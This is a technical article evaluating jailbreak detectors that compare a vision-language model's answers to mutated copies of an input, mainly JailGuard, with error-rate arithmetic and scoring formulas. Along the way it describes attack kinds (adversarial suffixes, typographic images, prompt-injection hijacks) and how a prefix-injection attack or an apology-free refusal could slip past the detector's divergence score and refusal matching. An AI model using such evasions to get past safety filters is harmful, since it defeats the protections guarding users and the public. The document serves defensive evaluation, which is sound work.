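# False positives and inference cost of jailbreak detectors that compare answers to mutated queries

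## How these detectors work and how their errors are counted

A vision-language model takes in text and images and answers in text. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway. The attack can be in the text, the image or the combination of the two. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) lists text attacks that include role-play, strings of characters found by optimisation, and conversations that escalate over several turns. The image attacks it lists include images with computed changes to their pixels, images with the forbidden words drawn into them (typographic attacks), and images so unlike the usual ones that the model's safeguards fail on them.

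A jailbreak detector is a program that determines which inputs to block. Many detectors look for signs of known attacks and tend to miss new ones. One family avoids this problem by comparing the model's answers instead of examining the input. Such a detector makes several slightly altered copies of the input, sends each copy to the model, and blocks the input if the answers differ too much. The model that the detector protects and queries is the *target model*. A rule that alters an input, such as rotating an image or inserting characters into a text, is a *mutator*. Each altered copy is a *variant*, and the number of variants each check sends to the target model is the *query budget*, or N.

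### The assumption behind the method

These detectors rely on the assumption that small changes break an attack more easily than they break a harmless request. This is plausible because a jailbreak has to convey a harmful request while preventing the refusal it would normally get, and preventing the refusal often depends on details such as exact pixel values or the wording of a template. If a mutator spoils those details, the model refuses. A harmless request has no refusal to prevent, so the model still describes a dog, for example, when the photograph is slightly blurred.

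The clearest early evidence concerns text. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd characters that an algorithm appends to a harmful request until the model complies. They changed a random share of the characters in suffixes that worked against two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. At nearly every level of change, the attacks succeeded at most half as often as before, and with some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters brought the success rate below 1%. Suffixes are probably the most brittle attacks, though. A long role-play in ordinary prose depends much less on any single character, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character-level changes give only moderate protection against such attacks. The defenses in both papers are related to the detectors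 that compare answers, since they also query the model with altered copies, but they combine the answers by majority vote.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues extended the assumption to images in *A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection* (2023). Their detector, JailGuard, relies on this assumption and measures how far the answers diverge instead of taking a vote.

### One image through the pipeline

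Suppose a user uploads a question and a picture, and computed noise in the picture's pixels would make the target model answer with hateful text about some group of people. The final version of JailGuard, with its default settings, handles this input in the following steps.

1. **Mutate.** JailGuard makes eight variants of the picture. For each one it draws a mutator at random from a pool of three: a blur (with a probability of 45%), a rotation by a random angle (34%) or a posterization, which reduces the number of colour levels (21%). A typical batch therefore holds three or four blurred copies, two or three rotated ones and one or two posterized ones (arithmetic).
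2. **Query.** The eight variants go to the target model, which writes eight answers. Where the noise has survived the mutation, the answer is still hateful. Where the mutation has spoilt the noise, the model refuses or gives an ordinary answer.
3. **Score.** JailGuard turns each answer into a *response vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes from these vectors a divergence for every pair of answers, by a formula built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from statistics. Answers that mean much the same get a value near zero.
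4. **Compare with the threshold.** If the divergence of any pair is at or above the *threshold* (θ), JailGuard flags the input as an attack. The largest of the pairwise values thus serves as the *divergence score* of the input. For images the default threshold is 0.025.
5. **Block or answer.** A flagged input goes no further. If JailGuard does not flag the input, the original picture goes to the target model and the user gets the answer to that. A harmless picture therefore costs nine model calls where an unprotected service would make one (arithmetic).

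Because the fourth step checks whether any single pair of answers diverges beyond the threshold, it can be enough for an attack to fail on one of the eight variants. A majority vote would miss such an attack, since the other seven answers would still look alike. In one example, an image attack on the vision-language model MiniGPT-4, Zhang and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.05, twice the threshold. Two text attacks had divergences of 1.12 and 0.22, where the threshold for text is 0.02. A harmless request for the code of a mock chat window, which some other detectors blocked because it contained the words "fake chatbot", stayed between 0.002 and 0.013.

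If the mutations break the attack in all eight variants, the model refuses every time, the refusals resemble one another, and the divergence score is close to zero. The score alone would miss this attack, so JailGuard also uses *refusal matching*. It searches the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and flags the input if every answer contains one, regardless of the score.

The assumption can fail for both attacks and harmless requests. Some attacks are not fragile, because the target model does not recognise them as attacks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which a supposed story writer asks how a character could take valuable items across a border without arousing suspicion. The model answers this as an ordinary question about a plot, so mutating the prompt does not bring back a refusal, and JailGuard misses the attack. Some harmless requests, such as asking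 for chat group name suggestions, get different answers every time. The detector cannot distinguish this *natural answer variation* from the effect of a broken attack.

### JailGuard and its data

*JailDAM* (2025), which presents a later detector, describes JailGuard as the earliest jailbreak detector for vision-language models. The preprint of *JailGuard* (2023) went through four versions between 17 December 2023 and 15 March 2025, and an ACM software engineering journal published *JailGuard* (2025) in December 2025. The first version reported 89.38% accuracy on images and 85.42% on texts, using a collection of 304 items. For the final version, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 11,000 items with 15 types of attack, and the accuracy on images was more than six percentage points lower.

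The target models were GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a text model from OpenAI, and MiniGPT-4 for inputs with images. Both date from 2023.

The text data consist of 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless texts. Half of the attacks are jailbreaks in the strict sense. The other 2,000 are hijacking attacks, also known as prompt injections, in which someone plants an instruction in a text so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. The planted task may itself be harmless, so a filter for harmful content can miss the attack, but the answers can still diverge when a mutation breaks the planted instruction. The harmless texts are a random sample from public collections of instructions for training and testing models, and include common-sense questions, role-play and logic problems.

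The image data are a tenth of that size, with 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. Half of the attacks use computed changes to the pixels and half are typographic. The harmless inputs come from the open training data of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, another vision-language model. A model may well answer more consistently on the kind of pictures it was trained on than on users' photographs and screenshots. If so, the false positive rate measured on these 600 inputs is lower than it would be in actual use.

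Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked. For the jailbreaks, they scored each prompt and its answer from 1 to 5 for violation of OpenAI's policies and kept those that scored 5. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining attacks by hand. They agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is full agreement), and a third researcher settled their disagreements. The team confirmed the hijacking attacks with a test framework from earlier work.

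This filter is sensible because an attack that the model already refuses does no harm. With it, recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, covers only attacks that succeeded on these two models. Another model may refuse an input that jailbreaks MiniGPT-4. The filter also removed almost all attacks of some types. Of 300 prompts from DeepInception, a method that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, only two passed, so the detection rate for that method can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

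### Counting the errors

A detector can be wrong in two ways, by letting an attack through or by flagging a harmless input. A table with two rows and two columns holds everything that is needed to count both. This one gives the result of JailGuard's default settings on the text data:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 3,444 | 556 | 4,000 |
| Harmless texts | 830 | 5,170 | 6,000 |
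| Total | 4,274 | 5,726 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions of these counts:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all inputs that the detector classes correctly: (3,444 + 5,170) / 10,000, or 86.14%.
- **Recall**, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that it flags: 3,444 / 4,000, or 86.10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks: 3,444 / 4,274, or 80.58%.
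- **The false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: 830 / 6,000, or 13.8%.
- **The base rate** is the share of all inputs that are attacks: 4,000 / 10,000, or 40%.

Zhang and colleagues define and report accuracy, recall and precision in their main results. The counts in the table and the FPR are calculated from those figures. A recall of 86.10% on 4,000 attacks means the detector caught 3,444. Precision was 80.58%, so it flagged 4,274 inputs in total, 830 of them harmless. These counts reproduce the published accuracy exactly. The FPR also matches a breakdown by type of input, in which Zhang and colleagues report that 86.17% of harmless texts passed, leaving 13.8% flagged.

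On the image data, the reported accuracy is 82.90%, the precision 74.00% and the recall 88.25%. (One summary box in the final version gives the accuracy as 82.09%, which must be a misprint, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,000 produces it.) By the same arithmetic, the detector caught 353 of 400 attacks, missed 47, and flagged 124 of 600 harmless inputs. The FPR is therefore 20.7%, so about one in five harmless image inputs would have got no answer. With only 600 harmless inputs, the 95% interval, also calculated here, extends roughly three percentage points on either side.

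Accuracy alone can obscure how high these rates are, as the other detectors in the comparison on text show. The last column uses the same kind of arithmetic as above.

| Detector (text data) | Accuracy | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default settings | 86.14% | 86.10% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swapping characters | 74.33% | 44.98% | 6.1% |
| A language model asked to judge the input | 72.55% | 87.78% | 37.6% |
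| Perplexity filter (flags text that a language model finds improbable) | 43.23% | 99.43% | 94.2% |

SmoothLLM and the judging model are within two points of each other in accuracy, yet the judging model flags six times as many harmless texts. A program that never flagged anything would be 60% accurate, because 60% of the texts are harmless. JailGuard is clearly more accurate than the other three, and it has a far lower FPR than the judging model at almost the same recall. Its advantage over SmoothLLM is less clear, because it catches nearly twice as many attacks but raises more than twice as many false alarms, and the table shows each detector at only one setting. A higher threshold would lower both JailGuard's recall and its FPR, but the table does not show how many attacks it would still catch at an FPR of 6%.

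To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing. Suppose three attacks have divergence scores of 0.40, 0.09 and 0.01, and three harmless inputs have scores of 0.015, 0.008 and 0.004. The attack has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. A threshold of 0.025 catches two of the attacks with no false alarm, and a threshold of 0.01 catches all three with one false alarm, but the AUROC is the same in both cases. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, for example, compares detectors by this measure. A good AUROC does not guarantee a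 tolerable FPR at the threshold an operator uses, so operators still need the table.

JailGuard is likely to perform somewhat worse in practice than Zhang and colleagues reported. They used 70% of the data to help choose the threshold, the pool of mutators and the probability of drawing each one, then computed the headline results on the whole collection, so most of the inputs in the tables above had already been used to tune the detector. JailGuard has few settings to tune, which limits how much it can have overfitted, but the results don't come from a clean test on unseen inputs.

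The other reason is the base rate, which affects only precision and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues included three harmless inputs for every two attacks because harmless queries outnumber attacks in real use. A public service would normally see a much smaller share of attacks than that. Recall and FPR do not change with the mix, since each is calculated from a single row of the table. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, because the same 13.8% FPR applies to many more harmless inputs for each attack.

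## Scoring how much the answers differ

A detector that compares answers has to turn them into one number before it can apply a threshold. The number should be high when one answer is a refusal and the rest are not, and low when the answers differ only in wording. JailGuard computes it with a multi-step formula. *JailGuard* also gives results for a simpler formula, for other ways of representing an answer and for counting refusals, so readers can see which parts of the score matter.

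### From eight answers to a divergence score

Once the target model has answered the eight variants, JailGuard goes through these steps:

1. It turns each answer into a response vector. To do this it looks up a vector for every word in a fixed table and takes the mean. The table comes with en_core_web_md, an English model in the open-source text-processing library spaCy. Words with similar uses have similar vectors.
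2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of response vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and smaller the further apart they point. The results fill a table S with eight rows and eight columns. Row i holds the similarity of answer i to all eight answers, including itself, so the diagonal is all ones.
3. It divides each row by its sum. The rescaled row Q_i has the entries Q_i(k) = S_ik / (S_i1 + … + S_i8), which add up to 1 and have the form of a probability distribution. The row describes which answers in the batch answer i resembles more and which it resembles less.
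4. It compares every pair of rows by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) · ln(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k)). This is zero if the two rows are identical and grows as they move apart. D_ij and D_ji usually differ a little, so JailGuard computes both.
5. It flags the input if any entry of D is at or above θ.

The score therefore compares two answers indirectly, by how each relates to the whole batch. The logarithm in step 4 only works if all the similarities are positive. With averaged word vectors they almost always are, because any two English texts share many common words, but anyone using a different kind of vector should check this.

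### A worked example

Suppose seven of the eight answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and the eighth has a similarity of 0.60 to each of them. This is roughly what happens if a mutation breaks an attack in only one variant.

Each of the seven answers has a row with one value of 1, six of 0.95 and one of 0.60, which add up to 7.30. Dividing by this sum gives rescaled entries of 0.137 (once), 0.130 (six times) and 0.082 (once). The eighth answer's row has one value of 1 and seven of 0.60, which add up to 5.20, so its rescaled entries are 0.192 (once) and 0.115 (seven times).

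The divergence of the eighth row from one of the others has three parts:

- 0.115 · ln(0.115 / 0.137) = −0.020
- 6 · 0.115 · ln(0.115 / 0.130) = −0.083
- 0.192 · ln(0.192 / 0.082) = +0.163

The sum is 0.060. (These figures come from unrounded values.) The divergence in the opposite direction is 0.048, and between two of the seven similar answers it is only 0.0004. JailGuard flags the input because the largest entry, 0.060, exceeds the text threshold of 0.02.

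If the eighth answer has a similarity of 0.85 instead, the row sums are 7.55 and 6.95. The three parts come to −0.0097, −0.0209 and +0.0353, which makes 0.0047, or about 0.005. This is a quarter of the threshold, so the input passes. The same calculation for other similarities gives:

| Similarity of the eighth answer to the other seven | Divergence score | Result at θ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.005 | let through |
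| 0.75 | 0.017 | let through |
| 0.60 | 0.060 | flagged |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | flagged |

The score crosses the threshold at a similarity of about 0.73 and rises steeply as similarity falls further, which explains the large differences between the values that Zhang and colleagues report for real inputs. The text attack with a divergence of 0.22 would correspond to a single odd answer with a similarity of 0.40, and the one with a divergence of 1.12 to a single odd answer at about 0.16. These figures are for N = 8. At N = 4, the odd answer at 0.60 would score 0.099, so a threshold only fits the query budget it was chosen for.

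If JailGuard averaged the 56 entries off the diagonal instead of taking the largest, the example with the odd answer at 0.60 would score 0.014 and pass, because most entries compare two of the seven answers that agree. An attack that fails on half of the variants is easier to detect. If four answers are refusals and four are harmful, with a similarity of 0.95 within each group and 0.60 between them, the largest entry is 0.110.

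The rescaling in step 3 produces a somewhat lower score when all the answers differ by a similar amount than when one answer stands out. Suppose each of the eight answers has a similarity of 0.60 to every other, as might happen with an open-ended harmless request. The score is then 0.039, about two thirds of what a single odd answer at 0.60 produces. At a similarity of 0.80, the score is 0.007, against 0.010 for a single odd answer. This reduction is too small to keep a harmless input from being flagged if its answers vary a lot.

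### When every answer is a refusal

Eight refusals with a pairwise similarity of 0.95 score only 0.0003, so JailGuard depends on refusal matching to catch them, flagging the input if every answer contains a refusal phrase.

If seven answers are refusals and the eighth is not, the rule does not apply and the decision depends on the divergence, which is usually high in that case. The rule also doesn't apply if all eight answers are refusals but one avoids the listed phrases, for example by saying that the topic is too dangerous to discuss. The divergence may well be low then, because that answer resembles the others. If it is, JailGuard would pass the original, unmutated prompt to the target model, where the attack still works.

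Sleem, Francois and colleagues criticise such phrase lists more generally in *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025), a paper on measuring the consistency of answers. They consider detection by fixed word labels neither generalizable nor stable. A classifier trained to recognise refusals would depend less on exact wording, but it would require running one more model on each answer.

The rule also flags a harmless request if the target model refuses all eight variants. This false positive probably does little harm, because the model would most likely have refused the original request as well.

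### A refusal that turns into an answer

A mean of word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same response vector. The mean also weights every word equally, so the longest part of an answer influences it most.

Attackers can exploit this by asking the model to refuse first. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, which reports a re-test of JailGuard on newer vision-language models, gives an example from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The prompt tells the model to begin with a moralizing rant and then open a new paragraph with a fixed sentence announcing that it will ignore the rules. This is called a prefix-injection attack because it dictates how part of the answer must start. The model simply refused one variant of the prompt. For another, it gave much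 the same refusal, followed by the fixed sentence and the harmful content. The two answers share a long opening, so their response vectors are close together, and JailGuard let the attack through.

By a rough calculation, this effect can be strong. Suppose the mean vectors of the refusal and the harmful part have equal magnitude and a cosine similarity of 0.60. If both parts have the same number of words, the whole answer has a similarity of about 0.89 to a plain refusal. With seven plain refusals in the batch, the score is about 0.002, a tenth of the threshold. For JailGuard to flag the input, the similarity would have to fall to 0.73, which would take a harmful part about four times as long as the refusal.

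Both printed answers in this example start with "I'm sorry". If the other six did too, the all-refusals rule should have flagged the input despite the low score. The re-test may have left out this rule, since the description of its JailGuard implementation mentions only comparing the largest divergence with the threshold. That would also explain some other misses, in which the model refused most variants of an attack and JailGuard found little divergence. The researchers warn that their configuration may be suboptimal and that consistent refusals may have made JailGuard look worse than it is.

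The score still has this weakness with the rule in place. An attacker could ask for a lecture on ethics that avoids the usual apologies, and then neither the phrase list nor the averaged vectors would reveal the change of direction in the last paragraph. One remedy is to compare the answers in pieces, such as the first and last hundred words, and use the largest divergence of any piece. This would need no further model calls, but it would give harmless answers more chances to differ.

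### Other vectors and another distance

If averaged word vectors are so crude, a better representation of the answers should help. *JailGuard* tests this on 1,000 inputs from the text data, with each of the eight text mutators separately, and reports the average accuracy:

| Vectors for the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| en_core_web_md (the default) | 81.70% |
| en_core_web_lg, a larger spaCy model | 81.90% |
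| bert-base-uncased, mean of the last layer | 80.20% |

Vectors from BERT, a 2018 neural network, did slightly worse than those from the spaCy table, even though they carry information the table lacks, because BERT gives a word a different vector in different sentences. The larger spaCy model gained 0.2 points, or two more correct decisions per mutator on 1,000 inputs. Zhang and colleagues kept the small model because it takes less memory and time.

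The result suggests that the quality of the vectors does not limit JailGuard on these data. Most of the attacks produce either a short refusal or a long harmful text, and even a crude average can tell these apart. Vector quality may still matter on other data, since the sample contains only attacks on one text model from 2023. Adding a few prefix-injection attacks would be enough for a representation that handles the end of an answer separately to do better.

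The other replacement swaps KL divergence for mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the entries in two rows of the similarity table, without rescaling the rows. In the worked example, the row of the odd answer at 0.60 differs from the others by 0.40 in two places and by 0.35 in six, which gives an MSE of 0.132. This is above the threshold of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues found for MSE, so the detector flags this input too. With the odd answer at 0.85, the MSE is 0.013 and the input passes. The cutoff is at a similarity of about 0.65, so in this example the MSE version allows a larger difference than the KL version does.

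On another sample of 1,000 texts, average accuracy was 78.20% with MSE and 80.40% with KL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to harmless inputs and attacks having closer values under MSE than under KL. This makes accuracy more sensitive to the exact threshold, they say, so a threshold taken from the training data works less well on new data.

A gap of 2.2 points may be partly due to sampling. The default combination of spaCy vectors and KL divergence scored 81.70% in the comparison of vectors and 80.40% in the comparison of distances, so two samples of 1,000 gave results 1.3 points apart for what appears to be the same method. Its average over the eight mutators on all 10,000 texts is 81.12% (arithmetic). KL may be a little better than MSE, but the choice matters little. Zhang and colleagues recommend MSE where computing resources are scarce, but the saving would hardly be noticeable,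 since both formulas work on a table of 64 numbers and the eight model calls take far more computation.

### Vectors that miss a "not"

Sleem and colleagues looked at a different weakness of embeddings, their poor handling of negation. A sentence and its negation share almost all their words, and their embeddings are often close together as well.

They took 161 harmful prompts from two public collections and labelled by hand which ones succeeded, because many prompts that one of the collections lists as successful do not jailbreak the model consistently. They then altered the prompts by inserting, replacing or swapping words or phrases, at six levels between 1% and 25%, and gathered ten answers for each. For every set of ten, they computed each answer's average similarity to the other nine and kept the highest average. A low value means that even the most typical answer differs from the rest.

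They computed this with both the cosine similarity of embeddings and NegBLEURT, a model trained to score how close two texts are in meaning and to react to negation. With cosine similarity, the middle 50% of scores for successful attacks overlapped heavily with the middle 50% for failed ones. NegBLEURT separated the two groups much better, though the overlap returned when the prompts were altered more strongly.

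This supports the view that plain embeddings lose important information. However, the comparison covers only successful and failed attacks, not the harmless questions that cause false alarms. It therefore does not settle how well a negation-aware score would work in a detector like JailGuard.

Unlike JailGuard, the detector that Sleem and colleagues built on this finding compares each answer with about 50 standard refusals. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, classifies every sentence of the answer as refusal, apology or information. The detector keeps the sentence with the strongest refusal or apology and trims it to 15 to 20 words. It then combines the NegBLEURT scores with embeddings and passes them to an Isolation Forest, an algorithm for finding outliers. An answer unlike the refusals counts as a successful attack. Sleem and colleagues report that the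 detector ranked first or second in accuracy for each model they tried.

The approach needs no threshold on the divergence, but it assumes that exactly one of the N samples is an outlier. It also seems unsuited to ordinary traffic, because a normal answer to a harmless question differs from a refusal too and would look like a successful attack. Prefix injection would also be a problem, since the extraction step would keep the sentence in which the model refuses and discard the harmful text after it.

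### Counting refusals instead of measuring differences

The simplest score uses no vectors. The detector searches each answer for refusal phrases and, using a majority vote as SmoothLLM does, blocks the input if most of the answers are refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested this with JailGuard's variants, so that only the scoring differed from JailGuard. Accuracy was 73.82%, recall 41.80% and precision 85.22%.

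The same calculation as for the divergence score gives 1,962 flagged inputs for this method, of which 1,672 were attacks and 290 were harmless. Its false positive rate was 4.8%, compared with 13.8% for the divergence score.

Counting refusals by keyword produces about a third as many false alarms as measuring divergence, and catches about half as many attacks. Which method is better depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they could do. Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are attacks, and both methods perform as they did in the test. Keywords would catch 42 attacks and block about 480 harmless texts. Divergence would catch 86 attacks and block about 1,370 harmless texts, or around 20 more blocked texts for each additional attack caught. The operator of a bank's chatbot with no dangerous information to reveal would probably choose keywords, or no detector at all.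 For a model that could help someone make a weapon, the additional blocked texts might be acceptable.

The low recall is partly due to the mix of attacks in the test. Half are hijacking attacks, and when one of these fails, the model goes back to the user's task, so its answer is unlikely to contain an apology. If the keyword method caught none of them, its 1,672 hits would all be jailbreaks, or 84% of the 2,000 in the test. The real share is presumably lower, since some hijacking attacks probably did trigger a refusal, but for an operator who worries only about jailbreaks, counting refusals would still work better than the overall recall suggests.

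Pooling the eight answers helped very little. Zhang and colleagues also tried checking just one of the eight, picked at random, for refusal phrases. Recall was 40.45%, and the FPR, calculated the same way, was 5.9%. A builder who settles for refusal keywords could therefore skip most of the queries.

The comparison can also use SmoothLLM's mutations, which insert, swap or replace characters. The table gives recall and FPR for both ways of scoring. The FPRs are calculated from the reported recall and precision. The keyword figures for SmoothLLM's mutations are for SmoothLLM itself, using the number of variants, from four to eight, that gave the highest accuracy.

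| Mutations | Recall, keywords | FPR, keywords | Recall, divergence | FPR, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's default pool | 41.8% | 4.8% | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM, inserting | 43.5% | 5.8% | 83.2% | 22.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swapping | 45.0% | 6.1% | 84.5% | 35.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing a stretch | 41.0% | 6.4% | 86.6% | 27.2% |

The divergence score roughly doubles recall with every kind of mutation and raises accuracy by up to 5.79 points, and Zhang and colleagues stress both results. With swapped characters, however, accuracy fell from 74.33% to 72.32% because the FPR rose to 35.8%. Garbled text often changes a model's answer to a harmless question without making it refuse, which raises the divergence but not the refusal count. The divergence score therefore depends much more on gentle mutations than the keyword method, whose FPR stayed between 4.8% and 6.4% throughout.

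### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is a score from research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. The idea is that a model which knows the answer to a question will give the same answer each time, and a model which is guessing will give different ones. To allow for rewording, the method counts meanings instead of texts. Applied to a jailbreak detector, it would work like this:

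1. Collect the answers to the variants. (For hallucinations, one asks the same unaltered question several times.)
2. Take two answers and ask an entailment model whether the first implies the second and whether the second implies the first. If both are true, the answers belong to the same cluster.
3. Repeat this until every answer has a cluster.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in cluster c.

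With eight answers, H is 0 if they all mean the same thing. It is 0.38 if seven agree and one differs, 0.69 if they split into two groups of four, and 2.08 if no two agree.

An attack that fails on a single variant scores 0.38, while a harmless request for names for a chat group, answered with eight different lists, scores 2.08. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the harmless request. The entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not how far apart they are, so a different list of names counts as much as a change from a recipe for explosives to a refusal. JailGuard's score has a similar problem with open-ended requests, but it does take the size of the difference into account.

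Clustering would normally group two refusals together even if they are worded differently. It would separate a plain refusal from one that continues with harmful instructions, because the longer answer implies the plain refusal but not the reverse. In principle this solves the problem of answers that share an opening, but in practice the result would depend on how well the entailment model handles long answers, since such models are usually trained on pairs of single sentences.

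Comparing the answers adds computation for the entailment model, not the target model. If each new answer is compared in both directions with one member of each existing cluster, eight answers need between 14 entailment checks, if they all agree, and 56, if none do. A small entailment model can process these in a batch. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) note for methods of this kind in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They argue that practical use requires reliable estimates from few samples. Eight answers is a small sample, so an estimate based on them can change only in coarse steps.

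"The Consistency Confound" seems to be the only paper from 2025 or 2026 that tests semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. It came from one of four attempts to have AI agents carry out a research project from the idea to the finished paper, which Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The other three attempts failed. A 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as first authors accepted the paper. Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing.

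The paper reports a negative result, that stronger alignment (the training that makes a model refuse) can break black-box jailbreak detection. A well-trained model refuses a harmful prompt in the same way every time, so the entropy of its answers is low. JailGuard's all-refusals rule addresses this problem. The problem is also partly one of labelling. If the model refuses a harmful prompt every time, a detector that lets the prompt through has done no harm, but this counts as a miss on a benchmark that labels the prompt as an attack.

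The agents clustered embeddings instead of using entailment, so their results do not show that semantic entropy cannot work. They tested a variant that lacks the property that would help against shared openings. The reviewers, three AI systems and one human, raised this and other limits, such as the small range of model families and the lack of comparison with stronger detectors. No one appears to have compared entailment-based semantic entropy with JailGuard's score on the same answers.

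Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adapt the idea to avoid generating N answers. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, they train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal states to estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak from a single pass, before the model writes anything. This requires training data and access to the model's internal states, which a detector that only compares answers does not need.

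Questions with short answers, such as "yes" or "no" or a few words read from a sign, don't need clustering by meaning. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) puts the answers of vision-language models into a standard form, so that "Yes." and "yes, it is" count as the same, then checks whether the answer changes when it blurs, crops or darkens the image or adds noise. It also measures the shift in the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words the model wrote, then doubles this shift and caps it at 1. The sensitivity score is 0.6 times the share of changed answers plus 0.4 times the capped value. If two of the four altered images change the answer and the confidence shifts by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.38.

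Prakash and colleagues did not test HalluPrism, a tool for diagnosing errors, on jailbreaks, but one of their findings is relevant. Its three scores (for altered images, for a blank image and for rephrased checks of what the image shows) were together good at telling kinds of error apart, but merging them with the confidence into one number could make the confidence worse at ranking which answers were correct. If blurring an image changes the answer, the blur may have broken an attack, but the picture may equally be hard to read, and the size of the change alone cannot distinguish the two.

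### A language model as judge

The last option is to have a language model judge the answers. For N = 8, judging separately whether each answer is harmful takes eight more calls. Checking all eight answers together for conflicts that suggest a broken attack takes one call with a long input, and comparing the answers in pairs takes 28 calls.

A judge that reads for harm can catch an attack that succeeds on all eight variants, while a score that measures differences cannot, because the answers don't diverge. If a hijacking attack plants a harmless task, a difference score can detect it when the answers diverge, but the judge has no harmful content to find.

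The closest available evidence comes from judges that read a single input or answer. The language model that judged text inputs in *JailGuard* raised many false alarms, including one on a request for red wines that go well with ribeye steak, apparently because the user wanted a bulleted list. On images, Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO, a method in which the vision-language model itself checks the input and its own answer for harmful content. ECSO had an accuracy of 70.70%, a precision of 82.42% and a recall of 34.00%, with recall ranging from 18% to 48% depending on the type of attack. These figures imply 29 false alarms among 600 harmless inputs, or 4.8%. JailGuard had a higher false alarm rate, 20.7%, but caught 88.25% of the attacks.

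The judge in that test was MiniGPT-4, a weak model by present standards. A current model would very likely do better, so the 34% is weak evidence of what a judge can achieve today. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a judge the answers to a batch of mutated inputs and compare its decisions with those based on a divergence score.

Judges add another source of random error. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that both the target model and the automatic judge can give different results on repeated runs, so an attack that succeeds once in ten attempts can look the same as one that always succeeds. The paper is about measuring attacks, and its remedy is to count a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations label the answer harmful. In a detector, this rule would lower both the FPR and the recall. If a judge recognises a particular harmful answer 80% of the time and its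 errors are independent, three verdicts will all label it harmful only 51% of the time. Judging each of eight answers three times also adds 24 calls to the eight that the detector has already made.

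## Choosing the mutations and the number of queries

A divergence score depends on how the detector mutates the input and how many copies it sends. Stronger mutations and more copies break more attacks but also disturb more harmless inputs, so a builder has to weigh recall against false positives in both choices.

### What the mutators do to harmless text

JailGuard has eight mutators for text. Random replacement, random insertion, random deletion and punctuation insertion change a few characters at random positions. Synonym replacement replaces words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Translation converts the text into a random language and back. Targeted replacement and targeted insertion also change characters, but concentrate on the sentences that probably carry the attack.

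Zhang and colleagues ran the detector with each mutator alone on all 10,000 texts, at N = 8. The FPRs below are calculated from their accuracy and recall figures in the same way as before.

| Mutator (text data) | Accuracy | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 81.40% | 65.70% | 8.1% |
| Random insertion | 81.31% | 70.18% | 11.3% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.73% | 79.15% | 11.6% |
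| Random deletion | 82.40% | 75.35% | 12.9% |
| Default mixture | 86.14% | 86.10% | 13.8% |
| Random replacement | 80.95% | 78.23% | 17.2% |
| Targeted replacement | 82.02% | 84.23% | 19.5% |
| Translation | 80.93% | 83.43% | 20.7% |
| Synonym replacement | 75.21% | 79.30% | 27.5% |

Punctuation insertion and translation are within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but translation produces two and a half times as many false positives. The default mixture of mutations lets 86.17% of harmless texts pass, compared with 79.27% for translation and 72.48% for synonym replacement.

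Published examples of altered prompts show why rewriting is risky. In one, synonym replacement turned a "hypothetical story" into a "supposititious fib". Translation garbled the same prompt and dropped a negation, so a character who never admits it can't do something became one who never admits it can. A harmless question that loses a "not" this way will get a different answer, and the detector will count the difference as evidence of an attack.

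Rewriting catches attacks that small changes miss. Inserting punctuation into a long role-play leaves its plot intact, and this mutator had the lowest detection rates of all on such attacks. Translation caught 90.31% of the attacks that use human-written templates. Synonym replacement caught 96.84% of the attacks from TAP, a method in which one language model keeps refining a prompt until it jailbreaks another.

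Targeted insertion tries to break long templates without rewriting everything. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each word occurs in the prompt, and give each word that count as its score.
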